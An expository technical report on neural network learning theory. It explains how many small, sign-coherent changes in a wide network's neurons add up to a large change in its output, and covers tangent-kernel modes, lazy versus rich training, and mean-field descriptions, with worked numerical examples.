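# How many small changes to a neural network's features add up to a large change in its function

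## The problem: weights barely move, yet the function changes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training fits the weights to examples through repeated small corrections. Around 2018, theorists studying very wide networks, which have many units in each layer, found that training can succeed even though the weights end up very close to where they started. This is possible because the network's output is a sum of a great many terms, and tiny changes to the terms add up to a large change in the sum if they are in the same direction. Changes in random directions almost entirely cancel out, so explaining how such a network learned requires explaining why the changes share a direction.

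### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network that shows the effect takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a single number f(x). Between the two sit N units, or neurons, which form the hidden layer; N is the width of that layer. Neuron i has its own list of weights w_i, one for each number in the input. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products to get w_i·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, φ(w_i·x), is the neuron's activation. The output is then

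f(x) = (α/N) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where the sum runs over all N neurons. The number a_i is neuron i's readout weight, and α is the output scale, a multiplier that the designer fixes in advance. A feature is a function of the input that the network combines with others to make its output; here each neuron's activation is one feature. The neuron's contribution is the amount it adds to the output, (α/N) a_i φ(w_i·x).

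*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what a learning system needs besides this architecture, namely data, an objective, and a learning rule with a starting point. Here the data are inputs paired with their correct outputs, which are samples of the target function that training is meant to reach. The objective is the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It is usually half the squared difference, averaged over the examples. To set the starting point, a computer draws every weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the readout weights are positive, half are negative, and the output is meaningless. The learning rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and then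 moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far. The list of all the derivatives is the gradient, and training repeats the step thousands of times.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training. The difficulty is interpreting those measurements.

### The puzzle

Simon and colleagues write that when very wide networks are trained from the usual random start, the weights and hidden activations "change only negligibly, yet these small changes accumulate" into a substantial change in the output function. In their proof in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) had already noted that each hidden activation moves less as the layers widen, while the collective movement stays significant.

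An illustrated tutorial, *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel*, animates the weights between two hidden layers as networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000 learn a small one-dimensional dataset. A careful viewer may notice some movement at width 10, but the weights appear not to move at the larger widths.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how much weights change during training. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and compared the size of the change in each weight matrix with the matrix's initial size. In the first and last matrices, this relative change fell as one over the square root of the width. In the matrices between hidden layers it fell as one over the width, so making the network a hundred times wider made the relative change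 a hundred times smaller. These figures are for whole matrices, and a few individual weights may have moved further than the rest.

### Coherent sums and random sums

If 10,000 terms of size 0.0001 all have the same sign, they add up to 1 in size. If each sign is an independent coin toss, the sum will typically be about 0.01 in size, a hundred times smaller.

The second figure, 0.01, follows from squaring the sum. The square contains each term multiplied by itself, which gives 10,000 positive products, and each term multiplied by every other, which gives nearly a hundred million products of either sign. With random signs, the mixed products cancel on average, leaving 10,000 × 0.0001², whose square root is 0.01. When the signs agree, all the mixed products are positive and add to the total. In general, a sum of N terms of similar size grows like N if they share a sign (a coherent sum) and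 like √N if their signs are random. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives the corresponding rule for the inner products in a network layer. The inner product of two vectors of length n grows like √n if they are independent with mean zero, and like n if they are correlated.

The terms do not all need to have the same sign. If 55 per cent of the 10,000 terms are positive and 45 per cent negative, the surplus of 1,000 positive terms adds up to 0.1, still ten times the typical total if the signs were random. A majority too small to notice in a sample of twenty neurons can therefore dominate the output of a wide network.

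Both kinds of sum appear in a network with N = 10,000 neurons and α = 100, where the factor α/N is 0.01 and the readout weights and activations have sizes around 1. At the start, each neuron contributes about 0.01 with a random sign, so the output is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A coherent change can move the output by another 1 if each neuron's contribution changes by only 0.0001, or one per cent of its starting size. The learned change can match the starting output in size, even though each part of it is a hundred times smaller, because its parts add up while the starting contributions largely cancel.

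### Why gradient descent supplies the shared sign

A single training example can show why 10,000 neurons with random weights would all change their contributions in the same direction. Suppose we train only the readout weights of the network above, and the correct output is 1 higher than the current one. To keep the numbers round, suppose also that every activation at this input is either +1 or −1.

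Raising a_i by a small amount raises the output by 0.01 times that amount if the neuron's activation is +1, and lowers it by as much if the activation is −1. With the squared loss and a learning rate of 1, gradient descent therefore adds 0.01 to the readout weights of neurons with activation +1 and subtracts 0.01 from those of neurons with activation −1. Each weight change shifts the output by 0.01 times the weight change times the activation. That shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0001 for a neuron with activation +1, and 0.01 × (−0.01) × (−1) = 0.0001 for a neuron with activation −1. Together, the 10,000 shifts raise the output by 1, to the target.

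The neuron's random sign enters twice, once when the gradient sets the direction of the weight change and once when the changed weight acts on the output. Because a number times itself is never negative, the products of weight change and activation agree in sign across neurons. The weight changes themselves show no such agreement, since about half are up and half are down. Randomly shuffling the same weight changes among the neurons would move the output by something like 0.01.

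Coherence also magnifies bad steps. With a learning rate of 3, the same neurons would raise the output by 3, overshooting the target and leaving the output twice as far from it as before.

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives that the update to any layer's weight matrix is an error signal at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input. The update is therefore correlated with the input. When the layer receives that input again, the products of each small weight change and its input can add up to a large change in the output.

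With many training examples, a change that helps at one input may hurt at another, so "sign" needs a more careful definition. Jacot and colleagues analyze a simplified model whose output is a sum of fixed random functions, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to the overlap between its function and the remaining error (target minus output), where overlap means the average of their product over the data. It raises the coefficient when the overlap is positive and lowers it when the overlap is negative. Each term's change therefore has a positive or zero overlap with the error across the dataset, though some terms may still change in the wrong direction at a single input. How much training at one input changes the output at another depends on an inner product of gradients, the tangent kernel.

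In *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop*, Boopathy and Fiete (2021) give direct evidence that the small weight changes in wide networks have this structure. They prove that in the limit of infinite width, under the scaling that keeps activations nearly fixed, the correlations within a layer's weight changes match the correlations among its inputs, weighted by the errors. They also trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, with between 8 and 512 filters per layer, and scored the match on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rose with width, and it was low when they randomly permuted the trained weights. The match was weaker in later layers and declined slowly during training as the weights drifted from their starting values, so the result is an approximation at ordinary widths.

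### The first-order approximation

The arithmetic above relied on a rule that holds for any smooth function of many weights. Write θ_p for the weights, whichever layer they belong to, and Δθ_p for the change in each. Then

change in f(x) ≈ Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) Δθ_p,

where the derivative ∂f(x)/∂θ_p says how fast the output at x rises as weight p rises. Each weight adds its gradient times its change, and the total is the sum over weights. The linearised network is what one gets by using this formula throughout training, with the derivatives frozen at their initial values. It is linear in the weight changes, although still a nonlinear function of the input.

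The formula leaves out terms that contain products of two or more weight changes. For example, if two factors both rise from 1 to 1.01, their product rises to 1.0201, while the first-order rule gives 1.02. A network has many such omitted terms, but in a network with one hidden layer their sum stays small because the second derivative is zero for any two weights that belong to different neurons, as the calculation in *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* shows. In the network of 10,000 neurons, suppose that each neuron's readout weight and activation both change by 0.01. The product of the two changes, times the factor 0.01, is one millionth. Even if all 10,000 of these omitted terms had the same sign, they would add up to 0.01, compared with a first-order change of about 1.

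Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, write the rate at which the output changes during training as a sum over weights of gradient times rate of weight change. This is the chain rule, and it is exact for any smooth network whose weights are adjusted continuously, provided the gradients are the current ones. Freezing the gradients at their initial values gives a linearised version of the network, an approximation that can fail. Lee and colleagues prove that, for small enough learning rates, the gap between a network and its linearised version shrinks as one over the square root of the width. They also found close agreement at practical sizes, including in a wide version of a standard image network.

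### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, the features stay almost fixed during training, and the linearised network describes learning well. In the rich regime, the features change by an order-one amount, meaning that the change neither shrinks to zero nor grows without limit as the network gets wider.

The term "lazy training" comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which showed that the behaviour depends on scaling and is not limited to very wide networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of the paper's experiments by training a network of 200 neurons to match a network of three neurons. They use the same architecture and target in both runs and change only the output scale. With a scale of 30, the loss drops though the weights hardly move. With a scale of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target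 neurons.

The puzzle therefore arises in its pure form only in lazy training, which may not be the most useful kind. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks of the kind used in computer vision performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and they thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the main successes of neural networks. However, Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, takes place close to the linearised regime. One cannot tell from a network's size alone whether its training is lazy.

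### What an account has to supply

The claim that many small changes added up can be wrong for a particular network, because the change in its function may have come from a few neurons that moved a long way. To make the claim definite, we first have to say which parts we are counting: single weights, whole neurons or patterns over the inputs. The same output change can be divided among any of these, and changes that are tiny for each weight may add up to a large change in a neuron with thousands of weights. We also need to know how far each part moved relative to its starting value and how much the output had to change. The signs matter just as much as the sizes, because 10,000 changes of 0.0001 can add up to 1, 0.01 or zero. Finally, the claim needs a test that it could fail. A simple test for the readout layer is to shuffle the weight changes among neurons. This keeps the size of every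 change but breaks the match between changes and neurons, so if the output changed because many small contributions had the same sign, most of the learned change should disappear.

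## Choosing the parts whose contributions are summed

The training step that raised the 10,000-neuron network's output by 1 can be counted as 10,000 changes of 0.0001 each or, with a different choice of parts, as a single change of 1. Theorists usually divide a learned change among neurons, weights, modes of the tangent kernel, or the singular modes of a linear network. This choice determines what counts as a feature, how many terms there are, how large each one is, and whether they add up exactly to the change in the output.

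### Neurons

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions both before and after training. The change in the output is therefore exactly the sum of the changes in the contributions, however far the weights have moved. For neuron i the change is

(α/N) (Δa_i φ_i + a_i Δφ_i + Δa_i Δφ_i),

where φ_i is the neuron's activation before training and Δ marks a change. The first term comes from the readout weight and the second from the feature, which here is the activation. Without the last term, which the first-order formula leaves out, the sum is not exact.

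Neurons are also natural parts because, in a network with one hidden layer, they affect one another's training only through the remaining error, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. If we knew how that error evolved, we could work out each neuron's history separately.

In a deeper network, the contributions sum exactly only across the last hidden layer, because neurons in earlier layers affect the output through the nonlinear functions of later neurons. Weight changes in earlier layers can also change the activations in the last layer. Counting neurons in the last layer therefore shows where the change reaches the output, but not which layer's weights produced it.

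### Single weights

The first-order formula divides the change in the function among individual weights, and each weight's contribution is its gradient times its change. The feature attached to a weight is then the gradient ∂f(x)/∂θ_p, regarded as a function of the input. For a readout weight this is (α/N) φ(w_i·x), the neuron's activation times a constant, so the two meanings of "feature" are nearly the same. For the hidden weight between input number x_j and neuron i it is (α/N) a_i φ′(w_i·x) x_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Lee and colleagues describe the linearised network as a model whose fixed random features are the gradients at the start of training. If training adjusts only the readout weights, the network and its linearised version are identical and the sum is exact.

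When the gradients change during training, the sum has to account for those changes. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) does this by applying the chain rule over all of training, which gives the exact change in the output if the steps are infinitely small.

Each weight's share of the change then depends on the route the weights take from their old values to their new ones. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, a and b, and both rise from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. If a moves first, it accounts for 1 of the increase and b for 2. If b moves first, the shares are reversed, and if the two move together, they get 1.5 each. Copies of a network saved before and after training are therefore not enough to divide the change exactly among its weights.

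*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides the change in training loss, rather than in the output, among the weights. Ordinary training steps are too long for the first-order formula to be accurate, so the paper also evaluates the gradient partway through each step, which keeps the accumulated error below 1 per cent. In an average step, only between 50 and 58 per cent of the weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss on the full training set. If the steps were tiny and went down the exact gradient of that loss, no weight could raise it. According to *LCA*, this fails in practice because gradients are estimated from small batches of examples, momentum carries over from earlier steps, and steps are too long.

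Summing the contributions of each layer's weights over all of training gave a much clearer picture. In ResNet-20, an image network, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss and all the others lowered it. The split between raising and lowering the loss can therefore be quite regular among layers even when it looks random among individual weights.

### Modes of the tangent kernel

Neurons and weights are pieces of the network, whereas a mode is a pattern over inputs. To find the modes, take n training examples and let r(x_j) be the remaining error at input x_j, that is, the target minus the output. With half the squared error averaged over the examples as the loss, and time t counted in steps, gradient descent moves each weight at the rate

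dθ_p/dt = (η/n) Σ_j r(x_j) ∂f(x_j)/∂θ_p.

Multiplying by ∂f(x)/∂θ_p and summing over the weights gives the rate at which the output changes at any input x:

df(x)/dt = (η/n) Σ_j K(x, x_j) r(x_j), where K(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p).

If the tangent kernel K(x, x_j) is positive, training that raises the output at x_j also raises it at x. If it is zero, training on x_j doesn't change the output at x. K(x, x) is a coherent sum because all its terms are squares. In the example with 10,000 readout weights, each gradient was 0.01 or −0.01, so K(x, x) = 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

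In the linearised network the gradients stay at their initial values, and so does K. The errors at the training inputs then obey

dr/dt = −(η/n) K r,

where r is now the list of n errors and K the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs. The table is symmetric, so there are n mutually perpendicular patterns of errors, called eigenvectors, that K/n merely rescales. The scaling factor of a pattern is its eigenvalue λ, which is never negative. Any list of errors is a sum of these patterns in certain amounts. If c is the amount of one pattern, then dc/dt = −ηλc, and therefore

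c(t) = c(0) exp(−ηλt).

Each pattern is a mode, and its error decays at its own rate without affecting the others.

Suppose there are two training inputs, and let the kernel be 1.1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. In one mode the two errors are equal, and λ = (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1. In the other they are equal in size but opposite in sign, and λ = (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1. Both outputs start at 0, and the targets are 3 and 1, which split into a common part, 2 and 2, and an opposite part, 1 and −1. At ηt = 10, the network has learned 1 − exp(−10), or almost 100 per cent, of the common part, but only 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 per cent, of the opposite part, so the outputs are about 2.63 and 1.37.

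If the two inputs are harder for the network to tell apart, with kernel values of 1.01 and 0.99, the common mode still has λ = 1, but the opposite mode has λ = 0.01. At ηt = 10 the network has the average right but has learned only 9.5 per cent of the opposite part, so its outputs are 2.10 and 1.90.

Each step of finite length multiplies the error in a mode by 1 − ηλ. The earlier example overshot because λ was 1 and the learning rate η was 3, which multiplied the error by −2.

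Slow modes also move the weights further. According to Lee and colleagues' closed-form solution for the weights, completely learning a mode whose pattern has length 1 requires a weight change of length |c(0)|/√(nλ). In the example with λ = 1 and 0.1, the common part has size 2 and requires a weight change of length 2, while the opposite part is half as large but requires a change of length about 3.2. Each change is spread across all the network's weights.

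### What the infinite-width theorems established

In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, so it is not obvious that its modes describe training. Jacot and colleagues introduced the tangent kernel and proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start approaches a fixed function, and the kernel then stays constant during training. The fixed function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights. The proof requires a smooth nonlinearity and takes the layers to infinite width one after another. Their formula for the limiting kernel has one term for learning in the last layer and another for learning in the layers below it.

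The division into modes follows from this result, as in the derivation above. The kernel table has one row for each training example, so the modes depend on the training data as well as the network.

Jacot and colleagues tested the prediction on 512 images of handwritten digits. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the error in the first mode should fall by 63 per cent in about 22 steps, and the error in the second mode should fall by the same proportion in about 930. They then chose a target that differed from the network's initial output only in the second mode, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In the infinite-width limit, the output should move in a straight line toward this target without changing in other modes. Wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower networks seemed to learn faster, probably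 because their kernels grew during training.

Lee and colleagues used the theorem to derive formulas that predict a network's outputs and every weight at any time in training from its initial outputs and initial kernel. In one test, a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each learned to tell horses from planes in 256 photographs, and the predictions closely matched its individual outputs and weights.

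The kernel computed from the actual network predicted that network's training better than the infinite-width formula did. Before training, a finite network's kernel differs from the infinite-width limit by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and in the measurements training changed the kernel by less than that. It is therefore better to compute a particular network's modes from the network itself. The approximation worsened as the dataset grew, and it could become much worse late in training under the cross-entropy loss, a common choice for classification that can keep pushing outputs up indefinitely.

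When the kernel changes, the modes change with it and no longer evolve independently. Domingos shows that the learned change at an input is still exactly a sum over training examples, with each example's error weighted by the kernel and accumulated along the path of training. This formula holds in both lazy and rich training, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It uses the gradients at each moment, and in rich training those gradients are partly learned. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the doubt Domingos draws from it about whether deep networks discover new representations.

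### Singular modes of a deep linear network

Simon and colleagues explain that a deep linear network is simplified in the opposite way to the linearised network. It has several layers but no nonlinear function φ, so its output is linear in the input but still contains products of weights. With one hidden layer it computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of incoming and outgoing weights. Its parts can change a great deal during training, and we can still solve for how they change.

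The solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They start from the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output and has a strength s. The feature is the amount of the input pattern that is present in x. Let a be the strength of the network's connections from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from there to the output pattern. Training should bring the product ab to s. Gradient descent gives da/dt = ηb(s − ab) and db/dt = ηa(s − ab), and hence

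d(ab)/dt = η(a² + b²)(s − ab).

This has the same form as the law for a kernel mode, with a² + b² in place of λ, except that a² + b² can change. If s = 1 and both a and b start at 0.01, the sum grows from 0.0002 to 2, and learning is slow, then fast, then slow again, which is the rich case. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the sum goes from 100 to 100.02, and the error decays almost exactly exponentially, which is the lazy case.

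The modes separate exactly only if the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, and the starting weights already line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation when the starting weights were small and random. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions, including the tangent kernel at every moment, without requiring the starting weights to line up with the modes. These solutions hold when the inputs are whitened, the two layers are balanced in a particular way, and the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

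| Parts | What "feature" means | When the sum is exact | What the division is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The activation | Always, for the last hidden layer | Comparing signs, and shuffling or removing parts |
| Single weights | The output's gradient with respect to the weight | Along the training path in tiny steps, or if only readout weights train | Locating the change in particular layers |
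| Tangent-kernel modes | A pattern over the inputs, built from gradients | In the linearised network | Predicting what the network learns first |
| Singular modes | An input pattern paired with an output pattern | In a linear network; the modes evolve separately only under special conditions | Studying features that grow during training |

### One large change or many small ones

The example with 10,000 neurons had one training input, so its kernel had one mode, which changed by 1. The same step can be correctly described as ten thousand tiny changes or as one large change.

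Deep linear networks show this more clearly. The starting weights that Saxe and colleagues use include an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer, which doesn't affect the output at any point in training. With one rotation, a mode of strength 1 passes through a single hidden neuron, whose incoming and outgoing connections both grow to about 1. With another, the mode is spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, each of which ends up with connections of 0.01 on either side and contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The contributions sum to 1 in both cases, and the two networks have the same outputs. In a network with ReLUs, such rotations would generally change the output because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the division into neurons is less arbitrary.

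The weight change can likewise be divided in many ways. The first-order formula is an inner product, so its total is the same for any set of perpendicular axes in the space of weights. One axis can always be chosen to lie along the weight change itself, which makes every other term zero. In the running example, the weight change has length 1 and the output's gradient along it is 1, so this one direction accounts for the whole change in output. A claim about many small parts is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason for choosing those parts other than the result they give.

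*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides the change in loss on each example among the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature, with a second-order correction. For a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by the shape of their total loss curves produced groups that corresponded to digit positions, while grouping them by the loss along single directions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. Sudden drops in loss along different directions at different times can add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that learning consisted of many small changes.

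### Features that people can read

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, usually use the word "feature" differently from deep learning theorists. Kunin and colleagues describe a feature in interpretability as a component of the network that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, a definition that generally lacks a precise mathematical form. In deep learning theory, they write, the features are the gradients that make up the tangent kernel, and "feature learning" means that the kernel changes during training. This definition is precise but reveals little about what the network has learned. Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated", but add that everyone requires at least some change in the hidden activations.

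A mode does not have to correspond to a concept. In the digit experiment by Jacot and colleagues, the largest mode had almost the same value for every image, so it carried almost no information about which digit an image showed.

The two kinds of feature sometimes coincide. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined a network with 512 hidden neurons that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 29, where the count returns to 0 after 28. Such networks are known to represent the two numbers as waves of various frequencies and combine these into waves in their sum and difference. The eigenvalues of the trained network's kernel dropped sharply after the 56th mode and again after the 112th. The first 56 modes matched the waves in the separate numbers, and the next 56 matched the waves in the sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, this second group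 scored 26.5 for the sum, compared with 1.8 for random patterns. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the leading modes matched grammatical categories better than a standard analysis of the activations did.

These networks were outside the lazy regime, so the infinite-width theorems do not apply to them, and Lin presents the link as an empirical conjecture. The second block came to match its waves only during training, but the first block already overlapped with the waves in the separate numbers before training. A network's kernel may therefore contain a pattern that people can read even if no feature learning has taken place.

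## How large each part's change is, and when features stay fixed

A feature stays nearly fixed when the network can reach its target through changes that are small compared with its neuron's starting values. In a network with one hidden layer, a single step of gradient descent is enough to show when this happens. The size of the change in each neuron's contribution depends only on the width N. The contribution's starting size depends on both N and the output scale α, so α determines how large the change is relative to the starting size.

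### One step on one example

We assume a network f(x) = (α/N) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x) with random weights, where the readout weights a_i, the activations φ_i, the slopes φ′_i and the input length |x| are all of order one. The network is trained on one example with squared loss and learning rate η = N/α², and its remaining error, or residual, is r.

The derivative of the output with respect to a_i is (α/N) φ_i. Gradient descent multiplies this by η and r, so the readout weight changes by

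Δa_i = (N/α²) · r · (α/N) φ_i = r φ_i/α.

The neuron's contribution then changes by

(α/N) φ_i Δa_i = r φ_i²/N.

As in the earlier example with activations of +1 and −1, φ_i enters twice, so every contribution moves in the direction of r unless its neuron has zero activation, in which case it does not move. Together the shifts change the output by r times the average of φ_i², which is of order one for any width and any output scale. The learning rate N/α² is chosen for this reason. The readout weights' part of the tangent kernel K(x, x) is α²/N times the same average, and the learning rate cancels the factor α²/N.

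The hidden weights give a similar result. The derivative of the output with respect to w_i is (α/N) a_i φ′_i x, so one step changes w_i·x by r a_i φ′_i |x|²/α. To first order, this changes the contribution by r a_i² φ′_i² |x|²/N, which again has the sign of r. Adding the two parts gives a total shift of

(r/N) (φ_i² + a_i² φ′_i² |x|²).

The output scale α cancels out because increasing it scales each weight's movement by 1/α and the contribution's response to that movement by α. Each contribution must shift by about 1/N in any case, since N similar shifts add up to an order-one change.

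The starting contribution, (α/N) a_i φ_i, is about α/N in size. Dividing the shift by this gives a relative change of about 1/α.

### Ten thousand neurons at different output scales

The table gives typical sizes for a network of 10,000 neurons with a residual of 1.

| Output scale α | Learning rate N/α² | Contribution at the start | Change in contribution | Relative change | Output at the start |
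|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% | 1 |

The output changes by the same amount whether α is 100 or 1. With α = 100, the readout weights and the inputs to φ move by about 0.01, so each neuron computes nearly the same function of the input as before. With α = 1, they move by about 1, as much as their starting size. Each neuron may then respond to quite different inputs, and a contribution that began with the wrong sign may change sign.

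A neuron's change can therefore be small compared with the change in the output or with the neuron's own starting contribution. In every row of the table, each neuron's shift is a ten-thousandth of the change in the output. The shift is also small compared with the neuron's starting contribution only when α is large, and only then does the feature stay almost fixed. Showing that each neuron supplied a tiny part of the learned change is therefore not enough to show that training was lazy.

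The last column follows from the rule that N contributions of size α/N with random signs add up to about α/√N. This limits how far a larger α can help. With α = 10,000, the starting output would be about 100, and training would have to remove it before fitting a target of order one. The residual would therefore start at about 100, and each contribution would start near 1 and change by 0.01, or one per cent, the same as with α = 100.

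Chizat and colleagues avoid this by making the starting output exactly zero. In their small networks, they pair neurons that have the same hidden weights and opposite readout weights, so the outputs of each pair cancel. In larger networks, they subtract the untrained network's output throughout training.

### What the first-order formula leaves out

In the earlier example with α = 100, the products of weight changes that the first-order formula omits added up to at most 0.01. For any α, a neuron's readout weight and activation each change by about 1/α, so the product of the two changes, multiplied by α/N, is about 1/(αN). If φ is curved, the formula also omits a term of the same size, ½ (α/N) a_i φ″_i (Δw_i·x)², where φ″_i is the second derivative of φ. Even if these terms had the same sign in all N neurons, they would add up to only about 1/α. When α = 1, that total could be as large as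 the first-order change, so the formula is no longer justified.

The omitted terms are often well below this limit. For a ReLU neuron that stays active during the step, the product term is r²|x|²/α² times the starting contribution, and the starting contributions largely cancel. For a linear network with three layers of weights, Karkada estimates the omitted change as the squared length of the change in a hidden layer, divided by the width. If each of N activations changes by 1/α, the estimate is 1/α², which is smaller than 1/α when α is greater than 1.

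### A criterion for any smooth model

The argument does not need a hidden layer, or even a neural network. Let e be the size of the error, G the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and C the size of its second derivative, or curvature. To remove the error, the weights must move a distance of about e/G. Over that distance the gradient changes by about Ce/G. As a fraction of the gradient itself, this is

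κ = eC/G².

If κ is much smaller than 1, the model can fit the target before its gradient changes appreciably, and training is lazy. Chizat and colleagues derive this criterion by comparing how much one small training step reduces the loss with how much it changes the gradient, both in relative terms.

For the network above, G² is about α²/N, the size of the tangent kernel. The curvature C is only about α/N, because second derivatives between different neurons are zero and the largest curvature is therefore that of a single neuron. The width cancels from the ratio, leaving κ ≈ e/α. If the error includes a random starting output of size α/√N, then κ is at most of order

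1/α + 1/√N.

Chizat and colleagues derive this estimate for neurons whose starting contributions average to zero. Their symbol α(m) stands for the whole factor in front of the sum, which this report writes as α/N. A wide network becomes lazy when the width times α(m) grows without limit.

A model with one weight can also be lazy. Suppose the output is α(w + w²/2), the weight w starts at 0, and the target is 1. With α = 100, w needs to move only to 0.00995, and the output's gradient rises from 100 to about 101. This model has only one part, so fixed features require a large output scale but not the many parts that a coherent sum requires.

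The size of the initial weights also affects the scale of the output. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every initial weight quadruples the output. Chizat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying α by four, if the learning rate is adjusted to match. A network can therefore be lazy because its initial weights are large, even without a large multiplier in its formula.

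A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so the features may barely change even if κ is large at the start.

### How long the approximation lasts

The criterion uses quantities measured at the start, but small departures from the linearised network can build up during training. Let T be the training time, with one unit corresponding to one step at the learning rate N/α². For a model whose starting output is zero, Chizat and colleagues prove that the weights move a distance of order 1/α over any fixed T. The weights of the real and linearised models differ by order 1/α², and their outputs differ by order 1/α.

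The dependence on training time T matters when training is long. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bounded the gap between the two outputs by a multiple of T²/α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, improved this to T/α. The first bound keeps the gap below a tolerance ε for a training time of about √(αε), and the second for about αε. With α = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these times are roughly 30 and 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors.

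Part of the improvement comes from a better estimate of how far the weights can travel. Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate proportional to the squared speed of the weights, and the loss cannot fall below zero. The total squared speed over training is therefore limited, so the distance travelled grows no faster than √T/α, whereas the earlier proof allowed T/α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin also show, using a one-weight model like the one above with a linear and a squared term, that no limit for models in general can be tighter than the new one by more than a constant factor.

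Long training times are common because networks learn some modes of the tangent kernel slowly. Suppose one mode takes about 1 unit of time to learn and another takes 1,000. With α = 100, T/α is 0.01 for the first mode and 10 for the second. The guarantee covers the first but stops applying long before the network has learned the second, so the features may have changed by then. Chizat and colleagues prove that if all the modes are fast enough for the given α, the gap can stay of order 1/α throughout training, provided that the starting output is zero, the loss is strongly convex (as the squared loss is) and the model can fit any small change in its outputs at the training inputs.

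These theorems assume infinitely small training steps and a smooth model, which excludes ReLU networks. The limit of T/α also requires the squared loss. For general losses, the known guarantees either require α to grow exponentially with T or assume that no mode is too slow.

### Following the population of neurons

With α = 1 the features move by an order-one amount, so freezing the gradients is no longer justified. Another simplification becomes available in a wide network. The output is now the average of a φ(w·x) over the neurons, and it does not matter which neuron has which weights. All that matters is the distribution ρ of neurons over the possible values of (a, w):

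f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start by multiplying out the squared loss. Apart from a constant, it contains one term for each neuron, which measures the overlap between that neuron's function and the target, and one term for each pair of neurons, which measures the overlap between their functions. Training favours neurons that match the target and discourages them from duplicating one another. The two effects combine into one rule for each neuron's weights:

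d(a, w)/dt = gradient, with respect to (a, w), of the average over x of r(x) a φ(w·x).

Training moves each neuron's weights in the direction that increases the overlap between the neuron's function and the remaining error. Each neuron contributes only about 1/N of the output, so removing one would hardly change the error. In a very wide network, all neurons therefore respond to nearly the same error, and a neuron's velocity depends only on its own weights and on ρ. Two neurons with the same weights will follow the same path.

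It is then possible to follow the density of neurons and ignore the individuals, much as a physicist describes a gas. If v is the velocity given by the rule above, the density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv).

This is the equation for a fluid that moves without being created or destroyed. The density in a region of weight space can change only when neurons flow in or out.

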